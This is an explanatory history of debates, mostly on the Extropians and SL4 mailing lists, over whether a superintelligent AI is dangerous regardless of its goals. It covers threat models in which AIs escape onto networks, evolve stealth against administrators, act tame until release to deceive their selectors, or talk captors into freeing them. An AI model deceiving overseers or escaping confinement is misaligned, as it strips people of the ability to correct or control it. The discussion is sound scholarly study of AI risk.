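# Does building a powerful AI mean building a dangerous one? The argument on the early mailing lists and since

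## The claim, the mailing lists and the terms of the dispute

Writers on artificial intelligence have disagreed for decades about whether an AI far more capable than people would be dangerous regardless of its goals. Subscribers to two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, debated this question at length from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and later writers on AI risk took up many of their arguments.

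### Terms

Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A locksmith has the capability to burgle houses. Disposition is what a system tends to do with its capability, including its aims and habits, and most locksmiths have no disposition to burgle anyone. Power is the ability to bring about large effects in the world, which takes resources and access as well as capability. A locksmith in prison still knows how to open locks but can do little with that knowledge. Similarly, an AI may pass every test of skill and still have little power because it has no money, network connection or body.

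An AI is hostile if it aims to harm people, and indifferent if it gives their welfare no weight. An indifferent AI could still harm people, just as a company that floods a valley for a reservoir drowns the voles there without meaning them any harm. An agent acts in the world to reach goals, while a tool only answers or computes when somebody asks. A supergoal is a goal an agent pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is one it pursues only as a means to another goal.

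The sentence "a powerful AI is dangerous" can be read in three ways. The weak reading is that such an AI could do great harm. The British statistician I. J. Good went at least this far in 1959, when he wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. The default reading is that a powerful AI will do great harm unless people work specifically to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this position on SL4, the mailing list he founded, as a former subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*. The strong reading is that no work can prevent the harm, so the only safe course is not to build the AI. The English writer Samuel Butler came close to this in 1863, when he called for the destruction of every machine. Luke Muehlhauser quotes both Good and Butler in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of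 early ideas about AI as a threat.

Much of the dispute comes from people switching between these readings. Someone shows that a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field) could kill everyone, then argues as if it would. Someone else describes one design that looks harmless, which is a fair answer to the strong reading but does not show that builders can do without special care, as denying the default reading requires. The three readings also need different evidence. The weak reading needs only one plausible way a disaster could happen. The default reading needs evidence about how an AI's aims usually turn out when nobody takes special care over them. The strong reading covers every possible design, so a single safe one would refute it.

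### The Extropians list

Extropians was the email list of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. The list began in 1991, and Finney (1996) recalled in *Re: The Extropian Principles* joining that August.

When the list moved to a new server in July 1996, the institute's president reposted its creed. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, named five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. He used "spontaneous order" to mean free markets and voluntary cooperation in place of central control. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he also wrote that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us". According to the list manager's welcome message, which McFadzean (1996)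 reposted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, many subscribers called themselves libertarians, and members would probably refute and finally ignore anybody who argued for socialized medicine. People who worried about AI on this list were therefore addressing optimists, and a proposal to put AI research under government control would probably have been unpopular.

The public archive of the extropians mailing list starts with the list's move in 1996. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* counts about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people. A reader who went through the archive for *a double feature on the extropians* was surprised by how much of the modern debate on AI and existential risk members had already covered in 1996.

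### SL4

Yudkowsky (1999) announced a first offshoot of the Extropians list in *LIST: Singularitarians*. It was a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity (the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence) as fast as possible. He wanted practical projects on it, and referred questions about ethics and whether a given future was desirable back to Extropians.

SL4 came next. It was running by 12 March 2000, the date of a list message that Greg A quoted in his reply on the *washington post article* thread. The name stands for Shock Level 4, the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised for how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. Foresight Institute advised in *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* that you have probably found your own level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones flaky. Readers tended to use the scale for what fascinated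 them, but Yudkowsky said in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that he had meant it to measure what no longer shocked them.

Yudkowsky ran SL4 more tightly than its parent list. He explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (2002) that it was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one, and advanced topics usually took priority over the basics. Many people belonged to both lists, so an argument that started on one often continued on the other.

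Seven names recur in the dispute:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which dates from July 2000. He coined the term Friendly AI, for an AI whose design makes its aims good for people and keeps them so.
- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the London School of Economics and later at Oxford. He afterwards named the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.
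- Robin Hanson, an economist. He reasoned about the far future from selection pressure, the tendency of types that copy themselves and gather resources better to become more common.
- Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer who had been on Extropians almost from the start.
- Eugene Leitl, a frequent poster who described the Singularity as times "perhaps too interesting for monkeys to survive".
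- den Otter, who signed with that name alone and was among the most insistent on the danger of superintelligence.
- Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin with his own proposal for giving an AI good aims.

### Why the question seemed urgent

These writers took the question seriously, though most people in 1997 would have thought it pointless. They shared beliefs about how soon superhuman minds might arrive and how quickly things would change afterwards, and those beliefs made the question matter to them.

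The oldest of these was Good's intelligence explosion. Chalmers quotes the 1965 version in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument also assumes that each improvement does not become so much harder than the last that the process stalls. Good had sketched the same idea in 1959 and added a condition, already treating the machine's aim as something its builders had to supply: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings."

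Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The mailing lists also took the word "Power" from his fiction, to mean a being of vastly superhuman intelligence. Vinge thought nobody could confine such a mind. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Over the years, the prisoners would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

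To get the concept examined properly, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it in 1998, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and anyone could join a two-week discussion on the Extropians list in September. Vinge reduced his claim there to two points, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that follows will be qualitatively harder to understand than past advances. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt jump to superhuman minds, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software.

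Vinge's second point is a problem for anyone arguing about the disposition of a superintelligence. If we are to it as insects are to us, we may be unable to say anything useful about what it will do. Finney (1998) answered this difficulty by noting that a butterfly understands nothing of human life, yet it avoids large animals, including people, and this instinct is in effect a crude and fairly successful prediction. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about minds they could never follow in detail. Nearly every position in the dispute depends on an answer like this, since nearly all of them predict how minds that nobody has encountered will behave.

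Hanson was more doubtful about the speed. He reckoned that if growth follows total computing power, and computing power keeps increasing at its present rate even once it dominates the economy, the economy might double every two years. He was not sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. The pace matters for the default reading because a slow change leaves people time to notice a bad disposition and correct it.

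Yudkowsky expected an abrupt transition. He thought it would come from a seed AI, an AI built to improve its own design repeatedly, which turns Good's argument into an engineering plan. *Re: Singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 1999) lists the requirements as a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code, and a poorly secured, internet-connected laboratory at Zyvex, a nanotechnology company. The transition would then be over "before anyone has time to panic". He offered this as a correction to Leitl, who expected a long period of turmoil.

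Nanotechnology in this setting meant machines that build things atom by atom, as Eric Drexler had described them in *Engines of Creation*, a book that both More and McFadzean recommended to newcomers. A program with access to such machines could act on the physical world, so its capability could become power very quickly. People might also use the machines to make weapons, perhaps ones that copied themselves, which might wipe out humanity before anyone built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* has a section on this possibility, "If nanotech comes first". The roboticist Hans Moravec had argued similarly in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that a culture that grows quickly has a better chance against viruses, asteroids and other dangers. Anyone who accepted this argument had a reason to build AI quickly, even if they thought it dangerous.

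Uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, was another possible route to superhuman intelligence. Vinge liked it because it "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments." Human minds plainly exist, so nobody has to show that an intelligent machine is possible in principle. The most conservative form of uploading would produce only a faster person, a weak kind of superhumanity. Uploading also appealed to people who distrusted artificial minds, because an upload would at least start out with human motives.

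### The main exchanges, 1997 to 2006

- January and February 1997. Bostrom (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, asks on Extropians what could motivate a mind able to rewire itself, and Hanson (1997), in a reply under the same title, proposes an alternative.
- July to September 1998. Finney and others argue over how far people can predict posthuman behaviour, and the Vinge discussion follows.
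- December 1998. Bostrom defends putting a premium on human survival when people design a superintelligence.
- February 1999. Members debate the control of posthuman minds, and Bostrom, in *Re: Posthuman mind control*, separates goals from emotions.
- August 1999. Leitl and Yudkowsky disagree about what surviving the Singularity would involve.
- September 2000. Yudkowsky and others argue on Extropians over what would make an AI friendly.
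- Early 2001. SL4 members discuss whether to release seed AI code openly, a debate to which Arctic Fox (2001), in *Re: Making HAL Your Pal*, directs Extropians readers that April.
- 2002. Yudkowsky stages his first AI-box games, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out.
- 2003. Hibbard and Yudkowsky dispute the design of a safe AI on SL4.
- 2006. Yudkowsky circulates a draft book chapter on AI as a global risk, and Hibbard replies to it.

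The archives are a good record of what people argued, but they don't reliably show who thought of it first, because the list's first five years are largely missing. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) was appalled to learn from another member, Harvey Newstrom, that the early list had been open only to paying subscribers, who could not copy posts to outsiders, and that nobody had archived the early days. An argument that first appears in 1996 may therefore be several years older. There may also be a later gap. Turing Church, in *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, dates the old archive from 1996 to 2003 and its official successor from October 2003, but a commenter on the interactive version says there is a gap of about a year and a half between the two.

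Some of the surviving records have missing names or wrong dates. *Re: Superintelligences' motivation* (1997), a reply to Hanson of 4 February, has no sender's name, but Bostrom evidently wrote it, since the writer explains what he had meant in the opening post. The index of *Extropians* messages for August 2000 gives its closing date as February 2036.

The posts are also informal. People wrote them quickly, often in answer to a single remark, and did not always define their terms. A post is good evidence of what its author thought that day but weaker evidence of a settled view. Yudkowsky is the clearest example. He wrote *The Plan to Singularity* as a programme he intended to spend his life on, and after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of it was obsolete.

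## The view that power alone makes an AI dangerous

Two subscribers to the Extropians list thought people should fear a superintelligence whatever its goals. Den Otter argued in 1999 that anyone who lives alongside a superintelligence has lost control of their own life. Eugene Leitl argued between September 2000 and May 2001 that AIs would evolve and that people would not survive the result. Yudkowsky, who in those years wanted to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, answered both.

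### Den Otter's argument from control

In March 1999 Yudkowsky and den Otter were arguing about which kinds of Singularity were acceptable. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) would accept only a Singularity in which he personally became a Power. He reasoned that people could neither resist a Power nor predict what it would do, so anybody else would be "100% at its mercy", as they would be if God existed. He thought no libertarian or individualist should agree to that.

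The argument applies to uploaded people as much as to AIs. Mike Lorrey, another subscriber, suggested giving the first candidates for uploading lie detector tests and something like an oath of office. Den Otter replied that rich candidates could bribe the examiners, and that even the most benevolent person might turn into a genocidal Power after uploading.

Den Otter's argument supports only the weak reading, that a Power could do great harm and nobody could stop it. He added that he would not run that risk. He did not show that a Power would probably harm anyone, because if its conduct really is unpredictable, he has no more reason to expect harm than help. His argument also requires that conduct to be nearly impossible to predict. If Finney was right that people can foresee a few simple things about such minds, some Powers may be much safer to live with than others.

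Yudkowsky replied the same day that this reasoning applies to human Powers too. If everyone sees every Power but themselves as an unacceptable threat, everyone has a reason to sabotage everyone else. A person's starting chance of being the single winner is then one in six billion, and Yudkowsky would not put anybody's chance above one in a hundred. He added that a Power that had once been den Otter might be unrecognisable as human in origin. Den Otter had himself said that a posthuman's ethics could change unpredictably. This is a serious problem for him, because becoming the Power may not protect the person who set out to become it.

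Yudkowsky concluded that den Otter would do better to help build an AI Power quickly, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile. He argued that if den Otter had a 1% chance of becoming a Power on his own, an AI with a 2% chance of treating him well was a better bet. This comparison leaves out the option of having no Singularity at all, which den Otter had said he would prefer to being at a Power's mercy. Yudkowsky dismissed that option because he thought people would destroy themselves with nanotechnology without superhuman help. He gave humanity at most a 30% chance of surviving. His most realistic dates were before 2015 for a nanotechnological war, 2020 for a seed AI and 2040 for the first human Power. The war did not happen by 2015, so he underestimated at least how long people could wait.

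Den Otter changed his proposal to address the sabotage problem. He now wanted a small group to pool its money and talent and transcend together at the same moment. By November, in *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, he said he objected only to somebody else having a head start. In the same exchange, Yudkowsky credited him with being the only person consistent enough to oppose human Powers as well as artificial ones. A simultaneous start would give the members roughly equal power, but each would still live among minds they could not predict, and people outside the group would gain no protection.

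### Leitl's argument from selection

Leitl's argument predicts how AIs would change over time. "I do not care what the AIs want", he wrote in April 2001, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. It was enough for him that they would be big, fast and powerful, grow exponentially, and have agendas of their own. Leitl (2001) set out most of the reasoning the next day in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, and posts from the previous autumn supply the rest:

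1. Hardware improves much faster than people's ability to write software for it. More and more of the world's computing power therefore runs bloated, buggy programs that use it badly.
2. Somebody finds an evolutionary method that uses this hardware much better. Such a method produces many variants of a program, tests them and breeds from the best. With it, the person breeds the core of an AI.
3. The AI gets into the network, either by accident or because its maker releases it.
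4. One system starts to improve itself, and each improvement helps it make the next. It wipes out its competitors.
5. The winner spreads and copies itself. The copies are imperfect and resources are limited, so the types that survive and copy themselves best become more common.
6. People soon lose control, and may then die "as a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism".

The fourth step came up in September 2000, when J. R. Molloy proposed breeding only from the friendliest AIs. Leitl replied in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* that the only AI that matters is the one that enters the loop of self-improvement, and asked why that one should stay friendly. The last step doesn't require the AI to be hostile, because people could die just from being in its way.

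Leitl and Ben Goertzel, whose company was developing an AI system called Webmind, disagreed about what selection would favour. In a message that Brian Atkins, director of the Singularity Institute, forwarded to Extropians, Goertzel reasoned that AIs on the Internet would not grow up among predators and prey. Their "fitness" would depend on being useful to people, so they would have no inbuilt urge for aggression. Leitl replied that AIs loose on the network would live among system administrators who hunted them and took away the hardware they ran on. He argued that this environment would select for stealth, cunning and efficient use of processor time.

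Leitl was less gloomy about the most intelligent AIs, and thought smart players could arrive at increasingly benign forms of cooperation. But he doubted that the whole AI population would become smart, since most living things on Earth are not intelligent. Another subscriber, CYMM, had suggested that advanced machines might move to some new physical environment and leave people alone. Leitl answered that a spreading population fills every niche it can reach, including the poor ones, so simpler descendants would stay behind even if the godlike ones left.

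Goertzel raised a similar worry in an extract from his own book. He imagined a community of compassionate Webminds, and then somebody introduces a selfish one. The newcomer does better than the rest, others see that selfishness is an advantage, and the compassionate society dissolves. He proposed that compassionate Webminds refuse to deal with selfish ones, but conceded that the selfish ones would learn to disguise themselves. He was still hopeful, because he expected Webminds to adapt faster than people do.

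### Whether selection would act on a single mind

Yudkowsky objected mainly to the fifth step. He could find no supergoal that would make it useful for a superintelligence to branch into many competing species, except an explicit drive to reproduce and diversify at its own expense. Leitl replied that anything that copies itself imperfectly under limited resources is subject to selection, whatever it intends, so the branching does not depend on a goal.

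That reply is correct about selection in general, but it leaves a gap in Leitl's argument. He accepted that selection needs a population, yet his fourth step leaves only one system alive, so he had to explain how one would become many again. He argued that a system that stops growing has a limited reach, and must set up a remote copy of itself to act further away. He thought it absurd to suppose that all such copies would stay identical and never intrude on one another.

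Leitl also saw a second way for one mind to become many, which he and Yudkowsky had already discussed in late 1998. He thought that some part of a large enough mind would sooner or later mutate and spread like a brush fire. Yudkowsky answered that the complexity of such mutants grows only with the logarithm of the available computing power, so the defences need to grow only that fast too. By this rule, a mind that went from 10^30 to 10^36 operations a second would face mutants only about a fifth more complex. Yudkowsky didn't derive the rule, and it covers only accidental mutations, since he did not expect deliberate attacks.

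The disagreement resurfaced on SL4 in January 2004. Perry Metzger held that selection occurs wherever resources are limited and several actors compete and pass on their characteristics, and that getting rid of it would be like getting rid of gravity. Yudkowsky gave a longer list of conditions for selection, and Metzger (2004) answered them one by one in *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*. The last column below gives an assessment of how a single superintelligence that controls its own copying would fare.

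| Yudkowsky's condition | Metzger's answer | A single superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited resources | Already part of his own claim | Meets it once growth runs into physical limits |
| Frequent death, which frees resources | Many single-celled species have no appreciable limit on lifespan and still evolve; less prepared entities will die when they meet better prepared ones | Fails it unless it often destroys copies |
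| Several competing types with heritable traits | Any change creates more than one class of competitor | Meets it only if its copies act for themselves |
| Substantial variation in those traits | A little is enough to start with, and different experiences add more | Can keep variation low by checking copies, but copies that learn will drift |
| Substantial variation in reproduction | Slight advantages build up like compound interest | Fails it while it decides how many copies to make |
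| Correlation between traits and reproduction | Crucial for DNA, less so for entities that design their descendants | Can choose which traits to copy |
| Many generations | Breeders have changed animals astonishingly in about a dozen | Depends on how often it replaces its copies |

So a single mind with firm control over its copies would escape most of the pressure, while many separately run AIs that often replace one another would meet nearly all the conditions. Metzger's best point against the single mind is that a distant copy has to learn in order to be useful, and two copies that learn different things are no longer the same, even if their original code matches. His example of fast evolution is weaker because it comes from Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals, in which people chose the parents. It mainly shows how quickly deliberate breeding can get results.

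Yudkowsky went back to Metzger's claim in 2007, in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, and asked how much selection pressure there would be. He used Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in average z = Cov(w, z)

Here z is a trait and w is relative fitness, an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance measures how much they vary together. Suppose half a population has a trait that gives it 10% more offspring than the rest. The covariance is about 0.024, and the trait's share rises from 50% to about 52.4% in one generation. If only one individual in a million has the trait, its share rises by only about one ten-millionth of the population in the first generation, but it would still reach half the population after about 145 generations. This is Metzger's compound interest. If no individual has the trait, the covariance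 is zero and the trait's share does not change.

A designer can block evolution by keeping variation close to zero. Yudkowsky's example was self-copying nanomachines with encrypted building instructions, a precaution the Foresight Institute had suggested. If one wrong bit scrambles the whole decrypted text, a copying error produces a useless machine instead of a slightly different one. Evolution also takes many generations. He estimated that a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and machines that had used up all the available matter might not go through even one more generation.

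A commenter on the essay pointed out that these are conditions for evolving complex new structures, which a disaster may not require. Suppose each nanomachine has a circuit that stops it copying, and one mutant loses the circuit. Its descendants could spread exponentially after a single step of selection. This helps Leitl's side of the argument considerably. A superintelligence already has complex abilities from its builders or its own redesign, so selection would only need to favour a version that had lost a restraint. The encryption might prevent such a loss in a nanomachine, but an AI that learns and rewrites itself is much harder to keep unchanged.

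### Later selection arguments

In 2004 Bostrom told SL4 members, in a message that Michael Wilson quoted, that he had finished an essay begun in 2001 on how "upward" evolution might end in dystopia. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, published the fullest recent version of the selection argument in 2023. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich set out and criticise his reasoning in *The Selfish Machine*.

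Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some variants must leave more descendants than others, and offspring must inherit the difference. He argues that AI development meets all three, because there are many AI systems, some succeed better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. He expects companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AIs to beat their rivals. They will pick the most effective agents, which he thinks will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking and weakly bound by morality.

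In Hendrycks's scenario, people themselves still choose the AIs, but competition pushes them towards bad choices. Unlike Leitl's scenario, it doesn't require an escape into the network or a single winner.

Boudry and Friederich object that Lewontin's conditions are not enough to predict which traits will spread. Dogs meet all three conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or not letting them breed. Which traits spread depends on who controls reproduction. When Boudry and Friederich wrote, people decided which AI systems to develop and release, and GPT-5 was not going to emerge from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Goertzel had made much the same point in 2000 when he equated an AI's fitness with its usefulness. Boudry and Friederich add that developers borrow ideas freely from one another, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens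 selection further.

They also doubt that competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish accidents. Nuclear power has also become safer over the decades. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than either, since it has so many uses and its makers understand its workings poorly. But they note that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity. Breeding sometimes went wrong, as when varieties of potato turned poisonous, but they deny that the breeders' ignorance made selection blind in the way that favours selfishness.

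Deception is a harder problem for Boudry and Friederich. An AI that understood how people were selecting it could act tame until after its release. They answer that an AI would do this only if it were already selfish, so the objection assumes what it has to explain. That is a good reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. But if selfishness arose in some other way, perhaps through a mistake in training, breeders who could see only behaviour might preserve the AIs that hid it best. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside as not Darwinian, which is reasonable for their paper but leaves the safety concern unanswered. They also note that a domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army might breed AIs for lethality.

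Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that the danger would be grave if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. This scenario is close to Leitl's third step, so their objection weakens Leitl's argument much less than it weakens Hendrycks's. Their only reply to the feral case is a version of Yudkowsky's, that intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of undergoing a blind one. In a blog post about the paper, also called *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry mentions that Friederich is much more worried about AI risk than he is.

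People discussing *Deconfusing AI and Evolution*, another later post on the question, disagreed in similar ways. One admitted that his optimism relied heavily on a superintelligence being very good at predicting outcomes. The worry is that foresight may not be enough with many independent actors, because each can see where competition is heading and still be unable to stop it alone.

### Finney's list of assumptions

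In October 2000 some Extropians were less concerned with evolutionary theory than with what Leitl proposed to do about it. He had talked of drastic measures against anyone developing a "wild" self-improving AI by evolutionary methods, and the discussion went on under the title "Eugene's nuclear threat". A post of 2 October broke his conclusion into separate assumptions. The archived copy has no sender's name, but Molloy replied to it an hour later and named Hal Finney as its author. Finney's assumptions were that

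- the evolutionary process produces an AI at all
- the AI does not hit a bottleneck as it improves itself
- the resulting superintelligence wants to wipe out humans
- it succeeds
- this would be a bad thing.

Finney had doubts about each one. Decades of effort had not produced human-level AI. Even if somebody built one, its complexity might grow faster than its intelligence, so it would become harder to improve as it got smarter. Molloy objected that a smarter brain is better at seeing how to improve itself. That is true, but the problems may still get harder faster than the brain gets smarter. Finney also thought that an evolved AI might be friendly or might find people useful. He expected it to begin with physical handicaps, and wrote that "super-intelligence is not omnipotence".

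Finney's last assumption is a value judgement. He did not recommend replacement by a more conscious and curious form of life, but he thought it might be "not entirely evil", unlike destruction by mindless nanomachines.

Someone who finds each of Finney's assumptions fairly plausible may still be wrong to expect the conclusion. Finney gave no probabilities, so the ones here are invented. If each of the first four assumptions has a 50% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%.

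However, the assumptions are not independent. If the first two hold, the AI is already superintelligent and so more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. If its chance of success is then 90%, the total rises from 6% to about 11%. The third assumption is also stronger than Leitl's argument requires, because in his scenario people die as a side effect, whether or not the AI wants to kill them. If there is an 80% chance that its growth would be lethal unless somebody stopped it, the total rises to 18%. There may also be several attempts, although a bottleneck that stopped one might well stop the others.

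Leitl gave another answer the following April. He argued that he did not need to be certain, because a non-negligible probability of catastrophe was enough to make the attempt "a monumentally bad idea". With about six billion people alive, a 6% chance of extinction is an expected loss of some 360 million lives. This is a good reason for care, but it does not justify every measure against an AI project. Drastic action does harm too, and Finney advised that before taking drastic action, people should remember how badly they foresee the future.

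### Waiting, uploading or building first

Leitl wanted people to "hold the horses until we're ready". When Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, asked what being ready meant, Leitl answered that people had to become less vulnerable, which he proposed to do by uploading. If people became digital minds and kept improving, they would eventually be indistinguishable from the AIs that threatened them.

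He admitted that uploading was the harder project. The brain has no clean design that an engineer can extract, so the first uploads would have to simulate individual nerve cells, which would be slow and use a great deal of power. An AI that had evolved on the same hardware would be many orders of magnitude more efficient. He therefore needed AI to be delayed, or it would arrive before uploading could save people from it. He also saw that uploading was itself dangerous, because people who uploaded early might grow impatient with those who hesitated, "in which case we're dead meat, too". He even considered uploading the unwilling and letting them choose afterwards whether to go on living.

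Atkins also pointed out that Leitl's own field was molecular circuitry, the kind of hardware his argument warned about. Leitl replied that uploads would need it as well. That is a fair answer only if uploading can keep pace, because the first step of his argument was that better hardware gives an evolved AI its opening when people cannot use that hardware well. He did not regard the Singularity Institute as a considerable threat, since it had few resources and had ruled out evolutionary methods. He feared the researcher Hugo de Garis, military projects and people writing evolving network worms, and thought the threat would not become relevant for two or three decades.

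Den Otter also wanted delay, almost regardless of the consequences, until he himself could transcend. In the meantime he recommended getting rich and moving to Mars or some other refuge in space, where research on uploading could continue. Yudkowsky asked why he should help build a Mars colony for somebody who intended to transcend alone.

Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion and wanted to build a Friendly AI before anyone developed advanced nanotechnology. He thought success with AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than success with nanotechnology would do to make AI safe. In April 2001 he supported this with a comparison aimed at Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had called for giving up certain dangerous technologies. Suppose giving them up has a 1% chance of removing all risk of extinction and a 99% chance of leaving a 60% risk, because rogue groups keep working in secret.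 The total risk is then 0.99 × 60%, or 59.4%. Suppose also that building an AI carefully carries a 20% risk. Someone who cannot accept any risk of extinction will choose the first option because it has a 1% chance of removing the risk entirely, even though it is nearly three times as dangerous overall.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on figures that were only illustrative. Relinquishment would be the safer choice if it worked more than two times in three, even with a 60% risk whenever it failed. It would also be slightly safer if a failed attempt left the risk at 20%, the same as building the AI. Leitl was asking only for time, not for relinquishment. Yudkowsky therefore asked him to explain why slowing down would reduce the risk, in as much detail as Yudkowsky had given for why it would increase it. In a post the next day, Leitl argued that people could use the time to learn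 to upload, but he did not estimate how long that would take or explain how anyone would hold back the other projects in the meantime.

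## The view that greater intelligence brings better morals

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build a superintelligence, partly because he thought it would need no special work on its aims. He expected a mind that intelligent to find out what was right and then do it. If he was correct, the default reading is false, because the intelligence that made an AI powerful would also make it good.

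### The case for leaving morality to the superintelligence

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote a series of blog posts that September about how he came to believe that greater intelligence brings better morals, a view he had abandoned years earlier. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls that, some time after he came across the Singularity in 1996, somebody told him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person. He thought this was obviously false, because he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics and because nobody can explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee. (In the dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, but if both betray, both do worse than if they had cooperated.) He concluded that superintelligence must bring "supermorality".

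By 1997 he had a more elaborate argument, which he reconstructed in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*:

1. Either some outcomes really are better than others, or none is.
2. If none is, then building a superintelligence is no worse than doing anything else, so this possibility gives no reason for or against building one.
3. People can therefore plan as though some outcomes are better, even if they don't know which.
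4. Philosophers have argued about which outcomes are better for some 2,500 years without settling it. The question is probably too hard for humans, so they need a superintelligence to answer it.

The second and third steps are a calculation of expected value. Let p be the probability that some outcomes really are better than others, V(A) the value of plan A if so, and c the value of every plan if nothing matters. The expected value of plan A is

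p × V(A) + (1 − p) × c

and plan A beats plan B by

p × (V(A) − V(B))

The constant c has dropped out, so as long as p is above zero, the plan to choose is the one that would be better if life had a meaning. Doubting that objective morality exists is therefore no reason to reject the argument.

Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he had put this account together from memory and did not trust it. His posts from 1998 support the outline, and in them he also argued that people who write their own moral beliefs into an AI are writing in guesses, some of which are probably wrong. An AI that redesigns itself may make these errors worse, since it uses its present values to judge each change. He therefore advised programmers to make the AI look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set.

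### The exchange with Bostrom, December 1998

Bostrom challenged this position on the Extropians list in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?". Yudkowsky had posted an argument that assumed nobody knows what the objective morality is. On 4 December Bostrom replied that people do know some of it, though perhaps not in detail or with certainty. For example, he said, probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun.

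People who already know some moral truths can use them to judge the plan. Bostrom, for example, felt sure that it would be right to wait a year if the delay would greatly improve everybody's chance of surviving the Singularity. He was not troubled by the thought that people want to survive only because evolution happened to make them that way, since the laws of physics, he wrote, may be arbitrary too and are still real.

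Yudkowsky answered about three hours later. He put the chance that such torture is not right at 90% or more, and said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He also denied that his plan allowed him to use any means, because any being short of a superintelligence still had to respect the rules of social cooperation. He didn't mind when the Singularity came, as long as it was in the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry only because humanity might wipe itself out first.

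But he thought Bostrom's concern for human survival was unnecessary. He argued that if it really is right for people to survive, superintelligences will follow the same reasoning and let them, and that if the reasoning is mistaken, they will be correct not to. He feared that human morality was wrong as well as arbitrary, and rewrote Bostrom's paragraph as a defence of the flat Earth by somebody living 500 years ago. He saw one way the plan could fail, which was that superintelligences might not follow morality at all. In that case, "we have a REAL problem", and he could think of no way to find out except to try it.

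Relying on this view was an enormous risk, since nobody could repeat the experiment if it went badly. In his next message, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, Bostrom wrote that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and that he saw no reason why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to accept that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but he thought its motivation to act on this would depend on how much weight it gave to morality. He therefore wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, and to link those drives to a moral system that placed great value on human survival.

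On 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer" and asked, "What if we get it wrong?" The AI might find that two of its values conflicted and try to remove the source of the conflict. He also asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, the AI might keep people alive for longer than anyone can imagine while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom, and he preferred a quick death to that. He thought errors in the original values would either cancel out, in which case the AI would reach the correct morality anyway, or build up until nobody could predict the result.

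He gave a 1% chance that such built-in constraints would lead to paradise when the alternative was extermination. People would also have to give up enhancing their own intelligence or accept similar constraints on themselves. He thought imposing lasting constraints on people would reduce the chance to one in ten thousand. He did not explain how he arrived at either figure. He also thought it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligences were kind to people.

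Bostrom (1998) replied the next day. He proposed that people first define a moral system that places great value on their own survival and on their gradual change into posthumans, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He did not think the definition had to be perfect, because a superintelligence could work out what people meant by their moral terms and how they intended to apply them.

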